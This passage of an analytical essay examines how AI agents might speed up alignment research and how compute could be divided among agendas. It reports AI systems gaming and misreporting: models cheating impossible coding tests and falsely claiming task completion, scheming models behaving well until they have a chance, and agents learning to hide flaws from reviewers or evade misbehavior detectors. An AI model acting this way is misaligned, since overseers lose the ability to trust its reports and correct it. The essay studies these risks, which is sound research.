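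AI labor can therefore greatly help formal work in alignment theory, provided that someone can state exactly what needs proving. No one has yet shown that AI helps comparably in posing the right question, and this limits what faster proofs can do for the field.

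## Whether more research output means more progress on alignment

The clearest gains from AI labor so far have been in output, such as higher benchmark scores, more experiments and machine-checked proofs. Alignment researchers want this output because it helps show whether an AI system is safe and how to make it safer. But agents could produce much more of it without teaching anyone much more about safety. If this happens mainly in empirical work, empirical agendas gain less from AI labor than their output suggests.

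Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go wrong in this way even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. They imagine a company that uses its current agents to do the alignment research for its next model. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming. If that probability is low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that such an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong. Their argument depends on several premises, some of which are much better supported than others.

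### Proxies for alignment

One premise is that nobody can safely measure a very capable model's alignment directly, because that would mean giving the model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and seeing whether it did. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, model organisms and measurements of a model's internals. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, can usually train a model, measure the ability they want, change the training and try again.

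Carlsmith accepts that this experiment is off limits but doesn't think that makes empirical research inadequate, because researchers often accurately predict what will happen in cases they have not observed. For example, someone who knows Bob well can hand him a butcher knife for the first time and be confident that he won't stab anyone.

This is a fair reply, but the prediction about Bob also relies on long experience of people with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AI models with a real chance to take over. A scheming model would also have a reason to behave well until it had that chance, and Carlsmith regards AI systems that subvert tests as a crucial problem. The premise is therefore strong for models much more capable than any studied so far, but weaker for current ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that current models' misbehavior is often easy to catch, because the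 models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. An agent that makes a current chatbot less sycophantic has fixed a problem that users have now, whatever the result implies about later models.

Somebody also has to judge how much a proxy reveals about the model the company wants to deploy, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at this. Interpretability may have had this problem a few years ago, when many new researchers joined the field. Some of their methods could account for 40–60% of what a model was doing when it showed a particular behavior, based on reconstruction loss, which measures how closely a simplified description of a model's activity reproduces the original. But the parts of a model that matter for safety may only appear in an explanation that covers more than 99% of the behavior, so these results, though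 interesting and not necessarily wrong, may have made the field seem to be advancing faster than it was.

Suppose a model deceives its users in one conversation out of 500. An explanation that covered 99% of its conversations could leave out every deceptive one. Agents could raise the share of conversations explained from 50% to 90% without getting any closer to explaining the deception. Interpretability research changed course at least partly because other researchers objected. If agents had been available, they could have produced many more results of the same kind, but they might not have raised those objections.

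This problem is more serious for some proxies than for others. When a tester tries to talk a model into giving dangerous instructions, the test closely resembles the misuse the company wants to prevent. An experiment on a planted hidden objective is less like its target, an objective that nobody planted. Agents could make the problem worse if they start to invent their own proxies. People devised the "performance gap recovered" score that Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents optimized. If an agent devises the next such score and it has a hidden flaw, every later study that optimizes the score will inherit the flaw.

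### Errors that reviewers miss

When a company trains agents on human approval, it rewards research that looks correct to reviewers. This rewards correct research only where reviewers can tell it from incorrect research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people are least likely to notice.

Suppose an agent writes 100 papers. Fifty are sound, 40 have flaws that reviewers can see and 10 have flaws that they can't. The reviewers reject the 40 and accept the other 60, of which 17% are wrong. The company then trains the agent on these decisions until the visible flaws disappear. The agent may have learned to avoid those flaws, so that it now writes 90 sound papers and 10 with hidden flaws. The reviewers would then accept all 100, and the share that is wrong would fall to 10%. But the agent may instead have learned to hide half of the 40 visible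 flaws and avoid the rest. The reviewers would still accept all 100 papers, but 30% would be wrong, and the reviewers could not tell which outcome had occurred.

There is little direct evidence about which outcome is more likely in research. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Models therefore sometimes fake success when they can't achieve it. But the companies caught these cases, so the reports are weaker evidence that models make errors nobody notices.

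Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Reviewers could easily fix this once they noticed it, but models can also pick up on subtler clues that people would not think to check for.

Demski developed a similar worry while trying to use models for mathematics. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), he describes asking for solutions to technical problems and getting plausible-looking proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him, and he took even longer to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1. He concluded that models strongly tended to produce convincing answers rather than correct ones when the two conflicted.

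Wentworth has argued that "slop", a term for low-quality, mass-produced AI content, is a more likely route to catastrophe than scheming, and Demski finds this plausible. In Wentworth's scenario, a company asks an early but powerful AI system how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance, and the company has no safe way to test it. The company then builds the superintelligence, believing it has solved the problem.

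One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. If its alignment ideas only sounded good, its ideas for improving AI should have the same fault, so it would not help anyone build a superintelligence. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether an improvement works in the short run and discard the ones that don't, but checking its long-term effects is much harder. He had watched a developer try an AI tool for building applications, call it magic after a few simple examples, and lose most of his excitement over the next few hours. Demski expects that people may need months or years to discover what is wrong with later systems.

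His reply explains how the same model could be useful for capabilities research and misleading about alignment. It also implies that slop should be less of a problem wherever checking is quick, and Lorell's Lean proof of the natural latents conjecture seems to support this. Demski's trouble with o1 is therefore a poor guide to what models can now do in formal work, though it is probably more informative about work that a computer can't check. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested drew conclusions their evidence did not support, although expert reviewers noticed.

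Researchers who know that AI-generated papers are unreliable may trust them less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. This would prevent much of the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear, but it would greatly reduce the return on AI labor. It would also require reviewers to stay skeptical as the number of papers kept growing, and they might start approving papers faster instead.

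### Ten papers with one assumption

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of papers even if each paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model is not scheming, but that share an assumption about how models work, such as that the model cannot manipulate its own training.

Suppose that, if the assumption is true, each paper's result is three times as likely for a safe model as for a scheming one. If the ten results are independent, together they favor safety by 59,049 to 1 (3^10). Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or scheming would now put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 59,000.

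Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, whether or not the model is scheming, and that all ten papers would then look favorable regardless. A scheming model would produce ten favorable results at least 20% of the time. A safe model can't produce them more than 100% of the time, so:

P(ten favorable results | safe) / P(ten favorable results | scheming) ≤ 1 / 0.2 = 5

The papers therefore favor safety by at most 5 to 1, and the same person should still think there is at least a one-in-six chance that the model is scheming.

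After the first few papers, more papers that depend on the same assumption add little evidence. If a safe model always produces favorable results, three papers favor safety by about 4.4 to 1, five by 4.9 to 1, and any larger number by just under 5 to 1. But if someone showed that the assumption had only a 2% chance of being false, the limit would rise to 50 to 1. At that stage, one good investigation of the assumption is more useful than any number of experiments that depend on it. The investigation might be an experiment that uses a different method or an argument that the assumption confuses two things.

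The 20% figure is invented, and the limit would be higher if the papers were still somewhat informative when the assumption was false. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, because copies of a model also share weights, training data and whatever biases their training rewarded.

There is some evidence for this outside alignment research. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. According to the same paper, the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

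High correlation makes a second opinion much less useful. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation *r*, the average of their forecasts has this share of a single forecaster's error variance:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts leaves 85% of the error variance, and averaging any number of them leaves at least 77%. When people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts leaves 47%, and averaging a very large number leaves about 20%. But some of the models' shared error may be unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from earlier research, which may have used quite different questions.

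*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids some of these difficulties by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Models did this substantially more often when they were more accurate, and when they shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If this trend continues, AI reviewers may share more of the errors they are supposed to catch as people come to depend on them more. However, all of this evidence comes from questions with definite answers, and errors in long research projects could be more or less correlated.

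A company can reduce the problem by using different models. Resolution plans to have models check their work against a model from another family. This is probably better than asking another copy of the same model but still far from an independent opinion. A company could also base its assessment on a few key papers, whose shared assumptions would be easier to find. But if an agent chose the papers, the company would have to trust the agent's judgement.

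### Whether later work would catch the errors

In most sciences, a wrong result eventually causes trouble for someone who tries to build on it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this way of catching errors has worked well in physics, but they think it has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with much confidence. In alignment, a company might deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

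Carlsmith is more optimistic because people have a good record of evaluating experimental research. But scientists built that record partly because they had time to find their mistakes. As he recognizes, researchers can try again if reward hacking ruins a capabilities experiment, but they may not get another chance if it causes a critical flaw in the case for deploying a dangerous model.

He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating AI research, because the same difficulties would delay profitable work in fields such as biology. He worries that the solutions might arrive too late, or only with much more powerful models that are more likely to scheme.

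Mistakes in most alignment research would not lead so directly to a catastrophe, however. If an agent wrongly claims to have found a good way to reduce sycophancy, another team will probably find out when it tries the method on a different model. The lack of safe feedback is a serious problem for the final judgement that a dangerous model is safe, and for errors that cause no trouble before then. It is a much smaller problem for ordinary experiments that researchers can repeat.

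Researchers can also get some of the benefit of later feedback by holding back part of their tests. The methods in the study by Chen and colleagues improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, so the agents had done more than fit the visible tests. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes training a model against a misbehavior detector from using the detector only to validate the result. Training against a detector can teach the model to evade it. A company that uses the detector only for validation avoids this, although it can still choose a bad model.

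Suppose a test catches 90% of scheming models and never flags a safe one. A company tries different training methods until one produces a model that passes. If half of the methods produce safe models, about 9% of the models that pass will be scheming. If only 5% of the methods do, about 66% will be. The test would reject about 45% of models in the first case and about 86% in the second, so the company should worry if it has to reject many models before one passes.

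A held-out test will not reveal an error that it shares with the visible tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts who priced bundles of mortgages estimated how likely the loans were to fail together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Testing their models on held-out data from that period would not have shown what would happen when prices fell. Similarly, a held-out benchmark for deception can show that a training method works on new questions without showing that it works when a model could really gain from deceiving people.

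### The effect on the difference in returns

Conceptual work has the same problems and fewer ways to deal with them. An AI-written argument about the nature of agency can appeal to its readers' biases just as an experimental paper can, and nobody can check the argument by repeating it on a different model. Ten such arguments from copies of one agent may also rest on the same mistake. Hidden errors therefore probably reduce the value of agents' conceptual work at least as much as that of their empirical work.

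Formal work is better protected because a computer can catch a wrong proof, but it cannot check whether the proof's assumptions describe a real AI system. Resolution expects its own theories to be simplified enough that experiments could always add to the confidence from a proof. If proofs and experiments each missed 10% of false results and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 1%. They would miss more if the theorists and experimenters shared a wrong idea of how models work.

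Bowkis and colleagues' argument therefore gives little reason to think that agents are more useful in conceptual than in empirical work, but it does give a reason to treat the measured advantage of empirical agendas differently depending on the question. The advantage is mostly real for problems such as reducing a known kind of misbehavior in current models, where researchers can repeat the experiments and see failures in ordinary use. It is much less informative about whether a far more capable model would be safe. Agents could produce a hundred times as many papers on that question, and the evidence might still favor safety by no more than 5 to 1.

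To get past such a limit, researchers need methods that do not share the same assumptions, or good reasons to believe the assumptions. Some of this is empirical work that agents might do well, such as testing a result with an unrelated technique. The rest is conceptual, so conceptual progress becomes more valuable as empirical results accumulate. But the return on AI labor in conceptual work rises only if agents can contribute to that progress. Until they can, the accumulating results mainly make the time of people who can do conceptual work more valuable.

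Counting papers or benchmark gains will therefore tend to overstate the return on AI labor in empirical agendas, especially after the first few results of a given kind. A better measure would be how much each new result should change an informed person's estimate of the risk, given what that person already knows and which assumptions the results share. Nobody seems to have measured the return this way for any alignment agenda.

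## How a portfolio divided by compute tilts toward empirical work

Alignment researchers disagree about which agendas are promising, and a funder dividing compute among them may not know who is right. One simple solution is a compute-proportional portfolio, which gives each agenda a fixed share of the compute, such as one matching the funder's confidence in it. A funder who thought interpretability and agent foundations equally promising would give each of them half. But the same amount of compute can produce much more research in one agenda than in another.

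### Automated researchers with different judges

The problem comes up in a proposal for training automated researchers that gives each alignment agenda a fixed share of compute. Each agenda has a school, a group of researchers who share standards for good work. A company could collect each school's ratings of past research and train a model to predict them. One model would then reward agents that work on interpretability, another would reward agents that work on agent foundations, and so on. No single group would have to decide what counts as progress for everyone. The fixed shares would also keep a school with easier standards from taking over the budget.

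This is only a proposal, and no AI company appears to have reported doing it. It would probably work less well for agent foundations than for some other schools, because agent foundations has few papers to rate. If Carlsmith is right that people are worse at evaluating conceptual work, its ratings would also be less reliable.

### Compute, output and progress

A funder controls each agenda's share of the compute but cares about its share of the total progress toward safe AI. Progress is hard to see, so the funder will be tempted to look instead at output, the amount of finished research.

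The speedup formula gave 6.9 for a project in which agents can do 90% of the work and 1.4 for one in which they can do 30%. Suppose an empirical agenda consists entirely of the first kind of project and a theoretical agenda entirely of the second, and that each used to finish ten projects a year. With equal compute, and enough people to do the parts that agents can't, the empirical agenda now finishes 69 projects a year and the theoretical one 14. The empirical agenda therefore accounts for 83% of the finished projects with half the compute.

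By McAleese's count, interpretability started out with 94% of the combined workforce of interpretability and agent foundations. If AI multiplied each person's output by 6.9 in interpretability and 1.4 in agent foundations, interpretability's share of their combined output would be about 99%.

Neither figure measures an agenda's share of progress. Some agendas try to solve a harder problem than they need to. For example, one team might try to prevent scheming by making a model behave well on every possible input. Another might look for the parts of the model that represent its objectives and work on those. Even if AI sped up both teams equally, the second might succeed much sooner.

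### When output determines the next budget

With fixed shares and unchanged speedups, the empirical agenda would produce 83% of the output every year. Its share of output would grow if the funder divided each year's compute in proportion to the previous year's output. The portfolio would then no longer be compute-proportional, but a funder could easily end up doing this unintentionally. If the compute shares are meant to match the funder's confidence in each agenda, and a long list of results raises that confidence, the more productive agenda will keep getting more compute.

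If output is proportional to compute, the ratio of empirical to theoretical compute is multiplied each year by 6.9/1.4, or about 4.9. It goes from 1:1 to 4.9:1, 24:1 and 120:1, so the empirical share of compute rises from 50% to 83%, 96% and 99%. A more cautious funder might move only halfway toward the latest output share each year. The empirical share would then rise more slowly, from 50% to 67%, 79% and 87%, but would still approach 100%.

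A portfolio could tilt toward empirical work even if agents were equally good at both kinds of research. Suppose two schools start with equal compute, and one school's reward model accepts 20% of its agents' results while the other's accepts 10%, only because the first school is more lenient. If each round's compute is divided by the number of results accepted in the previous round, the lenient school's share rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89% over three rounds, which would give schools a reason to lower their standards.

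Diminishing returns would limit the effect. A common way to represent them is:

output = a·c^b

Here *c* is compute, *a* is the output from one unit of compute, and *b* is a number below 1 that determines how quickly returns diminish. Suppose *b* is 0.5 for both agendas and *a* is 4.9 times as high for the empirical one. If the ratio of empirical compute to the other agenda's compute is *r* one year, it is 4.9 × √*r* the next. The ratio levels off at 4.9², or about 24, so the empirical share of compute settles at 96% instead of approaching 100%.

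### The effect of a larger budget

If *b* differs between agendas, fixed shares of compute no longer give fixed shares of output. For example, when *b* is 0.8 for an empirical agenda and 0.4 for a theoretical one, doubling each agenda's compute raises empirical output by 74% and theoretical output by 32%. The table assumes that the two agendas start with equal output and always receive equal compute.

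| Compute for each agenda | Empirical output | Theoretical output | Empirical share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 100 | 39.8 | 6.3 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 251 | 15.8 | 94% |

If a funder chose shares of compute that produced a reasonable balance of output today and kept them fixed, the portfolio could become very lopsided as the budget grew. Such growth is quite possible, given how fast OpenAI's use of research agents has grown.

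Nobody has measured *b* for any alignment agenda, so these values are guesses. Empirical work probably has the higher *b* where researchers can divide it into independent projects and check the results automatically. But agents may quickly use up the easy improvements on any one problem, as they seem to have done for Chen and colleagues. An empirical agenda can therefore keep a high *b* only if someone keeps finding new problems. If theory turned out to have the higher *b*, a growing budget would shift output toward theory.

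### What counts as output

These calculations treat an empirical project and a theoretical one as equal units of output, which is their weak point. A theorem and a ten-point gain on a deception benchmark have no common unit, so the size of the tilt depends on how one compares them.

Papers are easy to count but a poor measure of research output. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote a short paper for every attempt, about 1,500 in total, on ten alignment failures. Lorell's proof of the natural latents conjecture would count as one paper, so the empirical work would have 99.9% of the output. Counting only the best method for each failure would reduce the empirical share to 10 out of 11, or 91%.

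*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses publication counts to estimate how much of AI companies' research concerns safety, but its author concedes that the connection between the count and what it is meant to measure is dubious. The connection is probably even weaker when comparing individual alignment agendas, because a team can turn one set of experiments into several papers, while a theorist may work for years on one definition.

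Another measure is the time people would have needed to do the same work without AI. This makes a proof and an experiment comparable, but it gives full credit for projects that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand. It is also hard to apply to problems that people tried and failed to solve.

A funder could also ask people to rate the value of each result, but the schools' separate reward models would not help, since an 8 out of 10 from one school need not equal an 8 from another. The funder could treat the typical human paper in each school as one unit, but that assumes typical papers in the two schools are equally valuable. A joint panel would have to compare the two schools' papers directly, and its answer would depend on how many members came from each school.

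The next table applies several measures to the example in which the empirical agenda finishes 69 projects and the theoretical agenda finishes 14. Every project in that example would take people 100 days without AI.

| Measure of output | Assumption | Empirical share |
|---|---|---|
| Time people would have needed | 100 days per project | 83% |
| Human working time saved | 90 days per empirical project, 30 per theoretical one | 94% |
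| Papers | Two per empirical project, one per theoretical one | 91% |
| Rated value | The 59 extra empirical projects are worth a quarter as much as the original ten | 64% |

If raters thought one theoretical project was worth five empirical ones, the two agendas would have almost equal output. Anyone who claims that a portfolio tilts toward empirical work therefore needs to say what they are measuring. A funder can still fix shares of compute without choosing a measure, which is one attraction of the rule.

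### When experiments use up the compute

An agenda must use its compute to run experiments as well as agents, so if an empirical and a theoretical agenda each get half of the compute, the empirical one may run far fewer agents. If experiments use most of its compute, the portfolio can tilt toward theoretical work instead.

Suppose an empirical result takes one unit of compute to run the agents, and a theoretical result takes five because agents fail more often. If neither agenda ran experiments, equal budgets would give the empirical agenda five results for every theoretical one, or 83% of the total. If experiments used half of the empirical budget, its share would fall to 71%. If they used 80%, the two agendas would produce equal numbers of results, and if they used 90%, the empirical share would be 33%.

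Figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that a single line of research can fall on either side of the 80% mark. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, training accounted for about 19% of the combined cost of agents and processors in a standard run on a small model. In the week-long runs on larger models, processors would account for about 86%.

With the invented fivefold difference in agent compute, moving from the small runs to the large ones would reduce the empirical share of results from about 80% to just over 40%. The estimate leaves out some compute, such as that used to score the small models. But it shows why a portfolio divided by compute could favor interpretability on small models over theory, and theory over research that has to train large models.

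### What AI companies choose to fund

A neutral funder may never get to divide the portfolio. AI companies own most of the compute and the best unreleased models, so they will probably direct most of the AI labor that goes into alignment. They are likely to favor agendas where their staff can easily see why the problem matters and whether the work is making progress.

Infra-Bayesianism, part of the learning-theoretic agenda, is an extreme example. It is a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Even if it were the best route to alignment, a company would be very unlikely to spend its whole alignment budget on it. Its supporters might do better to look for a related agenda that a company would more readily accept.

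Human researchers already seem to respond to legibility. Of the safety teams that Arb Research lists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several work on interpretability, evaluations or oversight, but none has agent foundations as its stated subject. The closest is probably Google DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group, which does theoretical work on agents. The companies might have good reasons for these choices, but AI agents that inherited the same priorities would reinforce them.

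The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) gives some evidence of how such choices can work inside a company. It reports that OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term foundational research still received most of the company's compute. The dispute was not about alignment, and some of the teams that felt neglected worked on image and video models. But agent-foundations researchers would have to compete for compute in the same way, and they could not promise that their work would improve a chatbot.

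Legibility also affects the reward models. If a company's own staff choose which schools to include and whose ratings to collect, they may exclude an unfamiliar agenda before anyone has set the shares.

### What companies publish about their compute

No AI company seems to have published how it divides compute among alignment agendas. The available figures are for safety as a whole. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated a commitment to give at least 20% of the company's compute to safety, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. In September 2026, Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its compute from training toward safety, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026).

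Anthropic has gone further and measured its compute use. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published that same month, lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capabilities as capabilities work.

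The higher share for AI-run research may mean that safety work uses many agents but relatively little compute for large training runs, which would fit the idea that many alignment experiments need little compute. The share does not show which agendas those agents worked on. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Measuring by compute would therefore understate the effort people put into theory.

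At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. People with those backgrounds are better prepared for experimental and engineering work than for agent foundations, so the move probably tilts human labor further toward empirical work.

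Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish their compute allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and have outside auditors verify it. Their categories separate capabilities research from other research but do not distinguish among alignment agendas. They also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. Outsiders could sort these projects by agenda and estimate each agenda's share of the compute.

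One such sample would give only a rough answer. If interpretability used half of the compute in this category, the estimate of its share would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. An agenda with 1% of the compute would have a 26% chance of appearing in the sample. After a year of disclosures every two weeks, outsiders would have 780 sampled projects and could expect about eight to be from that agenda.

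The samples would still miss some empirical alignment work. Dean and Larsen count any research that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. A new training method that made a model both more honest and more useful would therefore not appear in the samples, while a theorem about agency probably would. Outsiders would have to allow for this before concluding that a company's alignment compute was tilted toward or away from empirical work.

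## Whether allocation should offset the difference or exploit it

A tilt toward empirical work may be reasonable. If agents make five times as much progress per unit of compute in interpretability as in agent foundations, a funder could give interpretability more compute because each unit produces more progress there, or less because interpretability needs less to make the same progress. The right choice depends mainly on whether progress in one agenda can replace progress in the other.

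### How the best division depends on substitution

Suppose agenda *i* receives *cᵢ* units of compute and makes *aᵢ* units of progress with each. The formula that economists use to combine labor and compute can also combine the agendas into overall progress, *V*:

V = [Σ wᵢ(aᵢcᵢ)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight *wᵢ* is the agenda's importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), now measures how easily one agenda can substitute for another.

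The funder has a fixed amount of compute. At the best division, moving a little compute from one agenda to another gains nothing, so the last unit must add the same amount to *V* everywhere. Differentiating *V* and dropping the factors that all agendas share, this means that wᵢaᵢ^ρcᵢ^(ρ−1) is equal for every agenda. Solving for *cᵢ* gives:

cᵢ ∝ wᵢ^σ · aᵢ^(σ−1)

Allocation exploits the difference when σ is above 1, because the more productive agenda gets more compute. It offsets the difference when σ is below 1, because the exponent on *aᵢ* is then negative and the more productive agenda gets less.

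Suppose two agendas have equal weights, and agents are five times as productive in the empirical one as in the theoretical one. As σ approaches 0, neither agenda's results are useful without the other's, as if every safety assessment needed exactly one theoretical result for each empirical one. The empirical agenda should then get 17% of the compute, which is enough to match the theoretical agenda's output. With more, it would produce extra empirical results that nobody could use without matching theoretical ones.

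At σ = 0.5, the agendas can replace each other a little. With equal compute, agents would produce five times as many empirical results as theoretical ones, but one more empirical result would be worth only 1/25 as much as one more theoretical result. Extra compute would therefore add only a fifth as much value in empirical work as in theoretical work, so the empirical share of compute should be 31%.

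At σ = 1, one more empirical result would be worth a fifth as much as a theoretical one. This exactly cancels the higher productivity of empirical work, so the best share is 50% however large the gap is. At σ = 2, an extra empirical result is worth about 45% as much as a theoretical one, so five of them are worth more than twice as much as one theoretical result, and the empirical share should rise to 83%. As σ increases further, the share approaches 100%.

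At σ = 1, the best shares equal the weights, so a funder who divides compute according to confidence in each school is acting as if σ were 1 and confidence were the right weight. A funder who lets compute follow output is acting as if results from different agendas could be added together. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, that process settled at an empirical share of 96%, which also maximizes total results.

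Nobody seems to have estimated σ for alignment agendas, and it probably varies a lot between pairs of agendas. Two techniques for finding hidden objectives are good substitutes if either would do. A benchmark for deception and a training method that reduces deception are complements, since agents like those in the study by Chen and colleagues need the benchmark to find the training method. Interpretability and agent foundations could be substitutes or complements, depending on whether interpretability researchers need a theory of what an objective is to find and remove dangerous ones.

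The best shares also depend on how many units of progress a theorem counts as, unless σ = 1 or the weights change to compensate.

### When one success would be enough

Alignment might need only one agenda to succeed. It would seem natural in that case to put everything into the most productive one, but this can be wrong. Suppose each of two agendas independently has a 50% chance of being workable at all, and compute determines how likely researchers are to finish the job if it is. An agenda's chance of success is then:

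0.5 × (1 − e^(−ac))

Let *a* be 5 for the empirical agenda and 1 for the theoretical one, with a total budget of 1. If the empirical agenda gets everything, its chance of success is 50%, which more compute can't raise because the approach may not work. If the funder divides the compute equally, the empirical agenda still has a 46% chance and the theoretical one has 20%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%. An equal division is almost exactly the best one in this example. Diminishing returns alone are enough to make dividing the budget better than giving it all to one agenda, even though either agenda could do the whole job.

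A smaller budget reverses the conclusion. With a tenth as much compute, spending it all on the empirical agenda gives a 20% chance of success, compared with 13% for an equal division. The theoretical agenda should get nothing until the budget reaches about 0.44 of the original. With ten times the original budget, an equal division gives 75%, while spending everything on the empirical agenda still gives 50%. Exploiting the difference could therefore be right for a funder now but stop being right as its budget grows.

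The example also assumes that one agenda might work even if the other does not. If both depended on the same assumption about how models work, so that either both were workable or neither was, the funder should put everything into the more productive one. An unpopular agenda is most useful as insurance when it would fail for different reasons than the popular one.

### The case for exploiting the difference

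The simplest argument for exploiting the difference is that compute is scarce and should go where it achieves the most. If agents can fix a known kind of misbehavior with about a thousand dollars of compute, it may seem wasteful to spend the same money on theoretical arguments that nobody can check.

Short timelines strengthen this argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the AI systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. The paper uses this to argue against racing, but the shorter time also affects how to divide compute. A short period with useful agents is like a small budget, and in the any-one-suffices example a small budget should go entirely to the agenda that can use it best. The period may also be too short to finish an agenda's serial work.

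The best reply is that more results per unit of compute don't necessarily mean more progress, especially when the results share a doubtful assumption. A short deadline also doesn't remove the need for any essential part of the work. If a company needs better concepts to judge whether its next model is safe, another thousand experiments won't replace them. It would do better to delay the model than to choose research because it fits the schedule.

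This reply is much weaker for current models. A company with a sycophantic chatbot should exploit the difference and let the agents work on the sycophancy.

### The case for offsetting it

The argument for offsetting is that the slowest necessary part of a project limits the whole. If alignment needs both experiments and a theory to interpret them, faster experiments soon stop helping, and the next unit of compute should go to the theory.

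The formula's weak point is its assumption that compute will help the slower agenda. With σ at 0.5 and agents 100 times as productive in empirical work as in theory, it gives theory 91% of the compute. If the gap is 10,000 to 1, a funder who followed the formula would give theory 99%, even though agents achieve almost nothing there.

The mathematics is correct but leaves out other ways to help. People also make progress in agent foundations, so a funder can pay theorists instead of buying compute. Theorists can also restate part of a problem so that agents can work on it, as Wentworth and Lorell did when they put their conjecture about natural latents in terms of information theory. Offsetting with compute makes sense when agents are somewhat worse at the slow part, but the funder should offset with people when agents are nearly useless at it.

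### Legible and illegible problems

A more radical argument against exploiting the difference is that progress on some safety problems may make the overall situation worse. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they probably won't deploy an AI system while the problem is visibly unsolved. They may deploy a system despite an illegible problem because they don't understand the problem or have never thought about it.

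On this view, solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time to work on the illegible problems. The expected value of solving a legible problem could therefore be low or even negative. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because decision-makers would then delay deployment until it was solved.

Suppose that at human speed, the legible problems would take 10 years to solve and the illegible ones 12, and that companies will deploy a dangerous system as soon as they have solved the legible ones. Without agents, researchers would finish 83% of the illegible work before deployment. If agents make legible work 5 times as fast and illegible work 1.4 times as fast, companies deploy after two years, with only 23% of the illegible work done. The world is then less safe than it would have been without agents, even though they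 sped up both kinds of work.

But if companies will deploy after five years whatever happens, agents would raise the share of legible work finished by then from 50% to 100%, and the share of illegible work from 42% to 58%. Everyone would be better off, so Wei Dai's conclusion depends on how far companies wait for the legible problems to be solved before deploying.

One commenter called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it, since leaders have not halted AI development even though alignment problems plainly remain unsolved. The commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself MechaHitler. But OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that companies sometimes slow down for a danger they can see. Leaders' willingness to halt probably falls somewhere between these two examples.

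*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a theoretical estimate of a similar effect. In its model, competing AI companies race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. Because most of the benefit remains, this is evidence against the view that safety work in general has negative value. But the model does not make the distinction Wei Dai cares about, between dangers that companies notice and those they overlook.

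The main counterargument, in Wei Dai's view, comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that solving legible problems can be a prerequisite for solving less legible ones. Researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Wei Dai questions how strong this dependence is and asks whether other, less legible problems would be better to work on.

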